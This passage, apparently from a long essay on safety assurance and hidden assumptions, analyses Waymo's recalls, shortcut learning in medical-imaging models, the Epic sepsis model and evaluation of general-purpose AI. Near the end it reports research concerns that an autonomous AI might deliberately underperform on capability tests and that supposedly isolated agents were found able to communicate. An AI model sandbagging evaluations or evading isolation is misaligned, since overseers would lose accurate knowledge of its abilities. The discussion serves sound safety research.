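An empty Waymo car met all four conditions in a Phoenix alley on 21 May 2024, while pulling over at low speed. The combination is more likely than it looks, because the third condition is part of almost any collision with a fixed object, and the first is probably common in alleys, where poles can stand on the tarmac with no kerb.

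On an ordinary street, the mapped edge would keep a car away from a pole even if the perception system had scored the pole wrongly. A fleet could therefore pass many poles safely and still hit one with no mapped edge beside it. Waymo changed both how its software responds to poles and the maps around them, so the fix should cover poles in other cities as well as the one in the alley.

In May 2024, NHTSA asked Waymo about seven collisions with gates and chains since December 2022. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo had already identified the problem and was working on it. The company kept its cars in service in the meantime, and it told the regulator about nine more collisions, the last on 11 December 2024. Nobody was injured. The improved software reached the whole fleet on 26 December 2024, and Waymo filed the recall in May 2025. The date of a recall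 is therefore a poor guide to when a company knew of a condition.

### A courtesy rule and the school bus

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. Waymo had long equipped its cars with features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, the company released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that, as a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road while the bus was still displaying its signals.

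The courtesy features had been safe until then only because the old prediction method rarely classified a car waiting at a school bus as being in the way. The new method was a routine improvement, and neither it nor the features were obviously dangerous. But as with the Ariane 5 software, a change elsewhere had removed the condition that made existing code harmless.

Most cars received the release in mid-September. On 22 September, Waymo's field monitoring recorded a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then went past the extended arm. Engineers later identified this as the first known case. They found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025). A fix reached every car between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the defect but no collisions.

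The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the later violations, in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading students. The car sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were out.

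The November fix could have worked as intended without preventing the January incident. It stopped cars from prioritizing courtesy over waiting, but the January car proceeded because a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. Asking for help introduces another assumption, that the remote worker can see the signals and will report them correctly. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published the account.

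On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said every car had the fix. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing the street.

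The fact that most of the incidents came after the fix doesn't show whether it helped. The defective software was in wide use for about two months. If NHTSA counted incidents until November 2026, the period after the fix was more than five times as long, or about four times as long excluding the summer holidays. If half the incidents came after the fix, the weekly rate would have fallen by about three-quarters. If nine in ten did, the rate would have doubled. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) notes that the regulator marked the total as confidential, and quotes Waymo's statement that its cars have received no citations since March.

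### Water that the car detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo identifies the defect as a failure to stop for such water on faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

The same sensor reading may fit both a puddle, where slowing down is reasonable, and a flood, where slowing down without stopping is a bad response. The designers had to decide how strong the evidence of a flood must be before the car stops in a fast lane, where following drivers may not expect a stationary vehicle. Waymo has not published how it set that threshold.

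### Closed lanes on the freeway

Construction zones caused Waymo more trouble than any other freeway condition. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the events up to June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the autumn totals from the newer recall documents.

- **11 and 19 April 2026:** Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones six times, five of them on the second date. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures and their response to them.
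- **18 May:** Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again.
- **16 to 29 June:** Waymo installed new software on all cars capable of driverless operation. It began to resume freeway trips on 25 June.
- **1 October to 6 November:** Eight closed-lane incidents occurred.
- **9 November:** Three more occurred.
- **11 November:** California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways.

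Waymo said that in the May incidents, cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding another hazard. Elliot Slade, a passenger, said the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged (Washington Times, 2026). The June software improved recognition of construction zones, changed how cars prioritise hazards and made them slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also got better at identifying planned closures and gave remote workers more ability to help a car that had entered one.

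In one of the autumn incidents, a group of three Waymo cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo replied that the Route 101 encounters had involved no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway trips in its other markets.

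The counts of 13 entries in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn are too crude to show that the June remedy achieved nothing. All 13 spring entries happened on three dates. When one closure confuses the software, every Waymo that passes may drive into it, so a count of cars reflects traffic that day more than the number of kinds of closure the software mishandles. Waymo had also restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period. A proper comparison would need the number of separate closures that its cars met before and after June, and how many of those at least one car entered.

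There is also a gap of more than three months between the June remedy and the next dated incident. The software may have worked well until conditions changed, a later update may have weakened it, or few cars may have encountered a difficult closure during the summer. But the later incidents show that the remedy was not enough to keep the cars out of closed lanes, which matters more for road crews' safety than whether incidents became less frequent.

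### Instances and classes

An *instance fix* prevents a system from repeating an event, while a *class fix* removes the assumption behind the event, so it also covers events that have not happened yet. When there are a great many rare conditions, as in Koopman's imaginary world with 100,000 kinds of surprise, a repair's value depends on which type of fix it is.

A class can be narrow or wide. The April entries belong to the class of planned ramp closures with warning signs. They also belong to a wider class of closed freeway lanes, which includes the gaps between cones in May. A still wider class covers temporary changes to the rules of the road made by someone with the authority to do so, including cones, a patrol car holding back traffic, a school bus's stop arm and an officer's hand signals.

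Waymo's repairs covered progressively broader classes of these conditions. The April measures dealt with freeway closures, the June software with construction zones more generally, and the November recall with closed lanes, whether or not there is construction. Each time, the company probably repaired the cause it could identify, which is what engineers should do first. The problem is that each new incident can be used to justify a slightly larger class in hindsight.

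Recordings offer a better way to judge a fix, as Uber's replay of the Tempe data showed. Waymo could run the June software and the October software on scenes from both May and October:

- If both versions handle May's scenes but fail on October's, the June remedy covered particular closures and missed others.
- If the June version also handles October's scenes but the October version does not, a later update undid part of the remedy.
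- If the result changes with small alterations to a scene, the remedy made failure less likely without removing its cause.

Such tests are limited because once the new software steers differently from the original car, the simulator has to estimate what the sensors would have recorded and how other drivers would have reacted.

A wider fix also has drawbacks. If cars treated every cone as a sign of a closed lane, they might stop for one that had fallen off a lorry. In its June filing, Waymo blames a tendency to rank other freeway hazards above the construction zone, and reversing that order everywhere could make a car hit another vehicle. The school-bus defect was also a conflict between two rules that each made sense alone. Developers who widen a rule therefore need to recheck situations where it conflicts with others.

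The second recall of November 2026 is a small example of the same problem. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports a collision in which a Waymo followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November. If the car dropped the instruction when it lost sight of the officer, an instance fix would make it remember hand signals for longer, while a class fix would cover any temporary instruction, such as a stop arm hidden by a passing lorry. Nothing Waymo has published shows which fix it chose.

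Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the California DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on the road. This is close to asking for a fix to a whole class of failures. "Other hazards" has no natural boundary, so no set of tests could cover it completely. The rule of three gives an idea of how much testing construction zones alone would need. If the cars met 3,000 closures without entering any, the 95 percent upper limit on the chance of entering the next one would be 1 in 1,000, provided that the closures were independent and resembled later ones.

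### Narrowing the domain as a first response

After the flood and both sets of spring freeway incidents, Waymo did not yet have a software fix, so it narrowed its cars' operational design domain (ODD) by restricting where or when they could drive.

Restricting where the cars drive has two advantages over new software. The first is speed. Waymo restricted driving near likely floods on the day of the incident, whereas the school-bus fix took from late September to mid-November. The second is that the company doesn't need to know the cause of the problem. The assumption that "the car will recognise a closed freeway lane" can be false without endangering anyone if no driverless car is on a freeway.

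The method works only if the company can tell in advance where or when the condition might occur. The company could not have used a map to predict the towed pickup, but freeways are easy to exclude because they are on the map. Aguilar Prieto (2026) notes in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas, so it could drop freeways and keep most of its service.

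Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at risk of flooding. This assumes that forecasts and maps identify where water collects, which they would not do for a burst main on a dry day. The cars' response to deep water had not changed. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it listed the remedy as not supplied and required Waymo to amend its report.

School buses would have been fairly easy to avoid because they run to a timetable. Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but the company declined because it believed its software updates were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) quotes the company's view that the updates had "meaningfully improved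 performance". That may have been true, but an effective suspension during Austin's school runs would have prevented the incident of 12 January. It would also have cost Waymo business at a busy time of the morning, and some of its passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who break the same law; five other vehicles passed the bus in that incident.

A restriction can also move risk instead of removing it. A car banned from the freeway takes ordinary streets, where it meets more junctions and pedestrians. To find out whether a freeway ban reduced injuries, a regulator would have to compare the risk on the two routes as well as count the closed lanes that cars avoided.

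### What Waymo's safety record shows

Waymo's crash record is a serious defence of its approach. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 95 percent fewer serious crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. If the comparison with human drivers is fair, these figures are better evidence of whether the service as a whole endangers the public than a list of eight recalls.

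Waymo describes such recalls as standard steps in its approach to safety, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The dates give this claim some support. Waymo corrected the whole fleet 16 days after the car hit the pole and 32 days after the collisions with the pickup. The school-bus software took 56 days from the first known event, and the June freeway remedy took 79 days from the first entry in Phoenix. The remedy for gates and chains took more than two years, which is still short compared with the 18 years of warnings before the Aloha accident. Waymo reported no injuries from the pickup, pole, gate or school-bus events, or from the closed lanes in the autumn.

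However, the 82 percent figure is an average, and cars with a low average crash rate can still be dangerous in some conditions. Suppose that human drivers had the same rate of injury crashes on every road, and that Waymo's cars had twice that rate on freeways, which made up 5 percent of their miles. Waymo would still have 82 percent fewer injury crashes overall if it had about 92 percent fewer on other streets. There is no evidence that its freeway record is this bad, but the total alone is not enough to rule it out.

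The figure also counts injuries but not close calls, so a car that passes a stopped school bus without touching anyone adds safe miles to the total. The analysis ended in June, so it includes none of the autumn's closed-lane incidents and almost no driving with the June remedy. The 270 million miles are plenty for measuring injuries, but human drivers would be expected to cause only about three deaths over that distance, which is too few for a precise comparison.

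Monitoring in the field can be an acceptable way to find conditions if the first failure is likely to be mild. Waymo's first collision with a pole was in an alley, and its first flooded car was empty. Uber and Cruise, however, learned of their assumptions when somebody died or was badly hurt. Since a closed freeway lane may contain a road crew, another incident there could be far worse than the 24 that Waymo has recorded. This supports California's decision to bar the cars from freeways while leaving them on city streets, where they have driven most of the miles behind the 82 percent.

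Finding these conditions early matters more as a fleet grows. The towed-pickup recall covered 444 vehicles in February 2024, and the latest two recalls each appear to cover 4,488, according to Rivers. The populations are not strictly comparable, but if each car drives about as far as before, a condition that the earlier fleet met once a year would now occur about ten times a year. Waymo would find it sooner, but would also have less time to install a fix before a car met it again.

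## Assumptions in machine-learned systems

Driverless cars recognise pedestrians and school buses with software built by *machine learning*. Instead of writing rules by hand, developers collect examples, such as photographs labelled "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", and a training program adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers match the labels. The developers then run the model on a test set of labelled examples kept out of training, and treat the score as evidence of how well it will work.

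Machine-learned systems still have the R and W of the claim W, S ⊢ R, but often nobody has written the specification, S. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, notes that developers use training data in place of a detailed specification of safe behaviour. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, see the appeal of leaving requirements implicit in the data, but warn that this makes rare events such as safety incidents hard to deal with, because developers still need concrete requirements to test against.

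The safety claim for a machine-learned system depends on the broad assumption that conditions in use will resemble the training and test data in every way that affects the model's answers. Developers know this in general terms, but no document lists the specific conditions the assumption covers. A collection of X-rays, for example, comes from particular makes of scanner and a particular mix of patients, some share of whom have already had treatment. The safety claim depends on these details even if nobody considered them. Airbus's belief that its filter could handle any fault in one data unit was too broad in the same way.

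### Equal scores, different behaviour

A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) introduces this definition and calls underspecification a key reason models behave badly in use. In one experiment, the researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, an arbitrary number that affects where training starts. Their accuracy had a spread of 0.1 percentage points on the standard test but 2.4 points on pixelated images. In another experiment, ten models for grading photographs of the retina diverged on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data.

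Many different rules can fit the same examples and score about equally well on the standard test, so the random seed determines which one the model learns. The spread in scores on pixelated images was 2.4 points, 24 times the spread on the standard test, which shows how little the standard test revealed about performance on other images. Pixelation is artificial, and a spread of 2.4 points may not matter in many uses, but a developer who retrains a model on the same data still has to test its behaviour in unusual conditions again, even if the standard score is unchanged.

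### The hospital and the chest drain

*Shortcut learning* occurs when a model relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the data but that its developers did not mean it to use. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a model trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The paper reports the model's performance as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from a network in Indiana.

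Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2 percent of NIH's, so about 91 percent of the pneumonia cases in the combined data came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20 percent of the X-rays without pneumonia. A rule that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai patient as higher risk than every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861. A separate model could also recognise the hospital from the image, correctly identifying 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images. When Zech and colleagues tested the pneumonia model on each institution separately, where recognising the hospital could not help, its AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

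They then built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the model did about as well in Indiana as on data from its own hospitals. When one hospital's rate was ten times the other's, the model scored higher on its own hospitals' data but no better in Indiana. This is better evidence of a shortcut than the original drop in performance, whose size is uncertain because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia.

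A model can also do badly on a group of cases that nobody has labelled as a group. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) calls this *hidden stratification* and examines a model that detects collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a drain into the chest. The model's overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. In the test set, 80 percent of the collapsed lungs already had a drain, so the overall score mainly described treated patients. The model was worse at detecting untreated collapsed lungs, which can be fatal.

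The drain was both a shortcut and the mark of a hidden subgroup. A radiologist discovered it by reviewing the model's mistakes and noticing how many of the missed cases had no drain, a method that depends on a person recognising the pattern. Experts can also list subgroups in advance, but only the ones they think of. The same researchers did this for a model that detects hip fractures. The model found 98.1 percent of all fractures but only 90 percent of the subtle ones, so it missed subtle fractures about five times as often as fractures in general.

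### Audits that look beyond patient records

Hospitals usually check a model for weak spots by comparing its results across recorded attributes such as age and sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this comparison cannot reveal a failure caused by an unrecorded property of the image. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise warns that clinically important failures do not always match the information developers have.

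Software can search for subgroups in which a model performs poorly. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts and used an algorithm to sort 22,281 test X-rays into 15 groups of similar images. The model's accuracy was about 90 percent in most groups but below 60 percent in some. Comparisons based on 20 recorded attributes had not revealed accuracy that low in any group.

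These results need careful interpretation because the algorithm sorts images partly by the model's own predictions. In a second dataset, of skin lesions, it found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions in which the model was right only 5 percent of the time. With only about 37 of 738 predictions correct, the model must have classified nearly all the benign lesions as malignant. Collecting a model's positive predictions in a dataset with few cancers would produce a group like this even if the lesions had nothing else in common. The skin-lesion groups did correspond well to lesion colour and size, which suggests that the algorithm did more than collect false positives. The X-ray groups matched none of the recorded attributes well, so a doctor would have to study the images to find out what was wrong with them.

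The search can also miss groups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes* explains that developers train models to ignore irrelevant variation. An algorithm that groups images by a model's internal representation may therefore lose the difference that causes the errors. Bissoto and colleagues partly avoid this by using a separate, general image model to describe the images.

### Eye screening in Thailand

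Google developed a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used it. They found that conditions in the clinics affected how well the model worked. Some clinics could not darken a room enough to take a clear photograph, and the model rejected images it could not grade reliably.

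The rule of rejecting poor images is safer than guessing, but it assumed that clinics could usually take good photographs and that patients could go elsewhere when a clinic couldn't. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* says the purpose of such field research is to learn how algorithms might help or "even inadvertently hinder" diagnosis.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a Thai trial that ran between December 2018 and March 2020, in which specialists checked every image as a precaution. It reports an accuracy of 94.7 percent for sight-threatening disease. Of 7,651 patients, 2,412 (31.5 percent) were referred, for reasons that included retinopathy, ungradable images and poor eyesight. A clinic manager would need the number of referrals as well as the accuracy, because someone has to see all the referred patients.

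### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. External tests, the best known of them at the University of Michigan in 2021, gave disappointing results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in such tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

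*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons, including that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the order, much like the chest drain, helps a model identify patients who are already being treated.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each customer can adjust to its own patients' data. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had made this adjustment. They compared the systems at the score that would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

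| Health system | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | AUC | Share of flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site, where the old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. However, the same score still meant different things at different sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases, and the software would not have warned the staff.

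The 60 percent figure also excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count was available, which excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30.1 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases, so the model caught about 42 percent of all cases. Doctors may recognise sepsis soonest in these patients, but a hospital that doesn't know about the exclusion will expect the model to catch more cases than it does.

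Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, without showing its scores to clinicians. Across three established definitions of sepsis, the number of cases in the same 198,494 visits ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. The requirement, R, is unsettled here, so a model can meet one hospital's requirement and fall short of another's even with the same patients and software.

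Dutta and colleagues also asked whether the model warned doctors of anything they did not already suspect. Under the definition used to train it, the AUC was 0.89. It fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, which is often an early sign of suspicion. Counting only scores from before blood cultures or antibiotics made no difference. Using another method, Wong and colleagues found a drop of no more than 0.03 at any of their four sites. The evidence is mixed, and a hospital can find out how the model performs there only by first running it without showing doctors the scores.

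According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in real time by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### How AMLAS treats good lighting

AMLAS, from the University of York, is a method for building a safety case for a machine-learned component. It requires developers to make implicit assumptions explicit. One of its examples is an object detector that works only in good light, perhaps because of its camera or because nobody collected pictures at night. For a pedestrian detector in a car, the process goes roughly like this:

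1. The developers describe the operating environment and record that the car will use the detector only in daylight, above a stated level of light.
2. They turn the general requirement to notice pedestrians into measurable ones. For instance, the detector must recognise that a person is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93 across the defined range of lighting.
3. They specify the data to match. A car that drives only by day needs pictures in sun and cloud, and one that also drives at night needs street lamps and headlights on dark roads.
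4. People independent of the developers test the model on data that played no part in training.
5. The finished car measures the light as it drives and hands control to a human if the level falls too low.
6. The safety case states each of these claims with its evidence, including evidence that the handover is safe.

A reviewer can now challenge the assumption, and the car can detect when it is false. But the fifth step relies on further assumptions. One is that the driver is ready to take over, which the operator of Uber's test car in Tempe was not. Another is that the camera can see whenever the light meter gives a bright reading, which is false when a low sun blinds the camera.

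The method works well for a condition that somebody has named. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6 percent of the training data came from men. They argue that the developers should have specified the balance between the sexes as a data requirement. Sex is an obvious attribute to check, but very few people would have thought of a requirement about chest drains before a radiologist noticed them.

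Burton writes the resulting promise as a contract. For every input i,

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

where A is the set of assumptions about the input and its context, M(i) is the model's output, and G is the guarantee, such as "every pedestrian within 50 metres has a box drawn around them". If A includes daylight, the contract promises nothing at night. Since nobody can prove such a statement for every possible image, Burton replaces it with a probability that G holds when A does. That probability depends on how often each kind of input occurs, which nobody fully knows for a task as complex as driving.

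Suppose a detector fails on one image in 10,000 in full daylight and one in 100 at dusk, and the assumptions A allow both conditions. If 1 percent of the test images show dusk, the measured failure rate is about 1 in 5,000, but for a customer who does 10 percent of their driving at dusk, the rate is about 1 in 920. Burton expects that for many applications no convincing safety argument will be possible until the developers narrow the scenarios in which the model has to work.

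### General-purpose models and the missing ODD

AMLAS mainly covers models trained for one task on examples with known right answers. General-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, accept text and images on almost any subject, and their developers can't know every way customers will use them.

Burton's contract supports an argument against using a general-purpose model in safety-critical work, because nobody can bound the claim that the model is safe. A safety claim needs a set of assumptions A, which for a driverless car comes from its operational design domain (ODD). A general-purpose model has no ODD, because its selling point is that people can use it for anything. If A admits every input, the guarantee is almost certain to fail for some of them. If nobody defines A, a failure rate is meaningless because nobody can say which inputs to count or how often each will occur.

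A safety case concerns a system in a stated use, and that use can have limits even if the model inside the system has none. For example, a hospital might use a general-purpose model only to mark possible collapsed lungs on X-rays of adults without a chest drain, taken on two named machines, before a radiologist reads every image. Those conditions are an operational design domain (ODD). *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly divides responsibility between the model's provider, which should supply evidence of the model's abilities and known limits, and the organisation that deploys it, which must show that the evidence applies to its own setting and decisions.

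This reply works only if something enforces the limits. Ordinary software can reject images from a third machine, but a written instruction telling the model to reject them depends on the model itself, whose behaviour is in doubt. The hospital also needs to know when the provider replaces the model with a new version, because its earlier tests may not apply to the new version.

The evidence also has to come from inside the limits, and examination scores are a poor substitute. For *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) selected 175 multiple-choice questions from a medical journal. Clinicians agreed that nobody could answer these questions without the accompanying pictures. GPT-5 got 66.3 percent right with the pictures and 37.7 percent without them. Guessing would give 20 percent, so the score without pictures is equivalent to knowing 22 percent of the answers and guessing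 the rest. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, the score without pictures fell to 20 percent, so GPT-5 had apparently been using familiar combinations of question and answers.

GPT-4o, an older model, scored only 3.4 percent without the pictures because it usually declined to answer, which is what a hospital would want. In a further test on 40 questions, the researchers swapped each picture for one that made a different option correct, and GPT-5's score fell from 83.3 to 51.7 percent. They acknowledge that some of the new pictures may have been harder to read. Newer models have since replaced those in the study and may do better. But a developer could repeat the test without pictures on any model in an afternoon, and a high score with the pictures is hard to interpret without that comparison.

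The missing ODD is therefore a sound objection to calling a general-purpose model safe in itself, but not to every application of one.

### Declaring the assumptions behind an evaluation

Limits on one application do not address dangers from what a model can do for anyone with access to it, such as hacking or designing biological weapons. Developers test for these abilities with *proxy tasks*, which stand in for the dangerous ones. If evaluators can't get a model to do the proxy tasks, they infer that it probably lacks the dangerous ability.

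Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, identify three assumptions behind that inference:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the proxy task cannot manage the dangerous task by some other route.
- The evaluators have brought out the model's full ability.

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think developers might be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is people misusing the model. For instance, evaluators can test a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. Barnett and Thiergart currently see no way to justify the assumptions for a model that acts on its own, because it might find ways to cause harm that no human has thought of, or deliberately do badly in tests.

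They add seven assumptions that developers make when they use today's models to forecast the dangers of future ones. One is that a warning sign will appear well before the dangerous ability. Suppose a developer runs its evaluations each time the computing power used in training doubles. If the dangerous ability needs only 1.5 times as much computing power as the warning sign, both can appear between two evaluations.

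Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions, except where this would help attackers, and to justify them to independent experts. They say development of high-risk models should stop if an evaluation reveals unacceptable danger or if the experts find the justifications inadequate. They also say the assumptions should hold "with very high probability". If there were ten independent assumptions, each with a 95 percent chance of holding, the chance that they all held would be only about 60 percent.

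Barnett and Thiergart judge that nobody can yet justify several of the ten assumptions, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would have to halt the development of such models. A regulator who thought a halt too severe could let development continue but still require developers to declare their assumptions and justifications. This would make weak justifications public, but would not oblige developers to act on them.

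Barnett and Thiergart do not claim that their list is complete, and an evaluation can rest on much simpler assumptions, such as that the participating AI agents cannot communicate. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR found that some supposedly isolated agents could.

### Rebutting a claim and undercutting it

Safety engineers have a technique for drawing out such doubts, which Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe in safety case templates written for the British defence laboratory Dstl. In their notation, a claim asserted without justification is an assumption. Reviewers then look for *defeaters*, which are reasons a claim might not be supported. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, and an *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt it.

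A model might be claimed to detect untreated collapsed lungs reliably because its AUC is 0.87. Its lower AUC of 0.77 for patients without a drain is a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence against the claim itself. The fact that 80 percent of the cases in the test had a drain is an undercutting defeater, because it would make the 0.87 weak support for the claim even if the model did well on untreated patients. Better test data can remove an undercutting defeater, while a rebutting one requires a better model or a narrower claim.

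Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops at which outside experts proposed defeaters for their templates. They have no settled way of combining the remaining doubts into one level of confidence, and call this a research topic.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* proposes a similar approach to regulators' decisions about AI, called a "Validity Case", in which an assessor asks which assumptions rule out other interpretations of a result. For example, a high examination score for GPT-5 might mean that the model reads medical images well or that it exploits the wording of the questions, and removing the images helps to distinguish between these explanations. The assessor also asks how the system affects its own data. A sepsis alert, for instance, may prompt a doctor to order blood tests, whose results then raise or lower the next score.

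The proposal allows action without a unique explanation. How much evidence an assessor should ask for depends on how severe an error would be, whether it is reversible and what the alternatives are. The proposal also calls for independent assessment where the consequences are severe or the assumptions are disputed, and warns that filling in a documentation checklist is not enough.

### Tracing an assumption without a specification

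The table applies the steps for tracing a false assumption after an accident to Ariane 5 and to the collapsed-lung detector.

| Step | Ariane 5 | Collapsed-lung detector |
|---|---|---|
| Find the decision | Engineers left a number conversion unprotected | Nobody decided to rely on drains; training produced the rule |
| Work out what had to be true | The number would always fit into 16 bits | Patients in use would have drains as often as those in the data |
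| Search earlier documents | Partners had agreed to the decision | There was no decision to record, so somebody had to count the drains afterwards |
| Check that the assumption mattered | A simulation with the real trajectory reproduced the failure | Separate scores with and without drains |
| Repair | Protect the conversion | Retrain the model, then test all its behaviour again |

The first and third steps are affected most. Without a specification, engineers have nothing to compare with the world, and a search for the person who made the mistake is likely to end with whoever chose the data. The repair is also less certain. An engineer can protect one conversion and leave the rest of a program unchanged, but retraining may change a model's answers to images that have nothing to do with drains. Such a change can also affect other parts of a system, as in Waymo's school-bus recall, where a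 new prediction method interfered with an older courtesy rule.

Lessons about what a system assumes of its operating conditions apply almost unchanged to machine-learned systems. A sepsis model moved to a new hospital needs testing there, just as Ariane 4's software needed testing under Ariane 5's flight conditions. A rule that rejects poor photographs needs testing in a real clinic, just as a lander's altitude filter needs testing over a cliff. Two models trained on the same X-rays would probably both rely on chest drains, even if they started from different seeds, so one would be a poor backup for the other.

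Experiments on a learned component can also be much easier to run than those on older machines. Zech and colleagues could vary the share of pneumonia cases from each hospital and retrain the model, and Gu and colleagues could delete the pictures from an examination. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested their suspicion about drains by adding labels to X-rays they already had, whereas Boeing would have needed an old, corroded fuselage to test its tear straps properly.

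## Finding and checking assumptions before a failure

An experiment to test an assumption about a learned component may take only an afternoon, but someone has to identify the assumption first. Engineers can search for assumptions systematically during design, keep a register of the ones they find, and program the system to check some of them as it runs.

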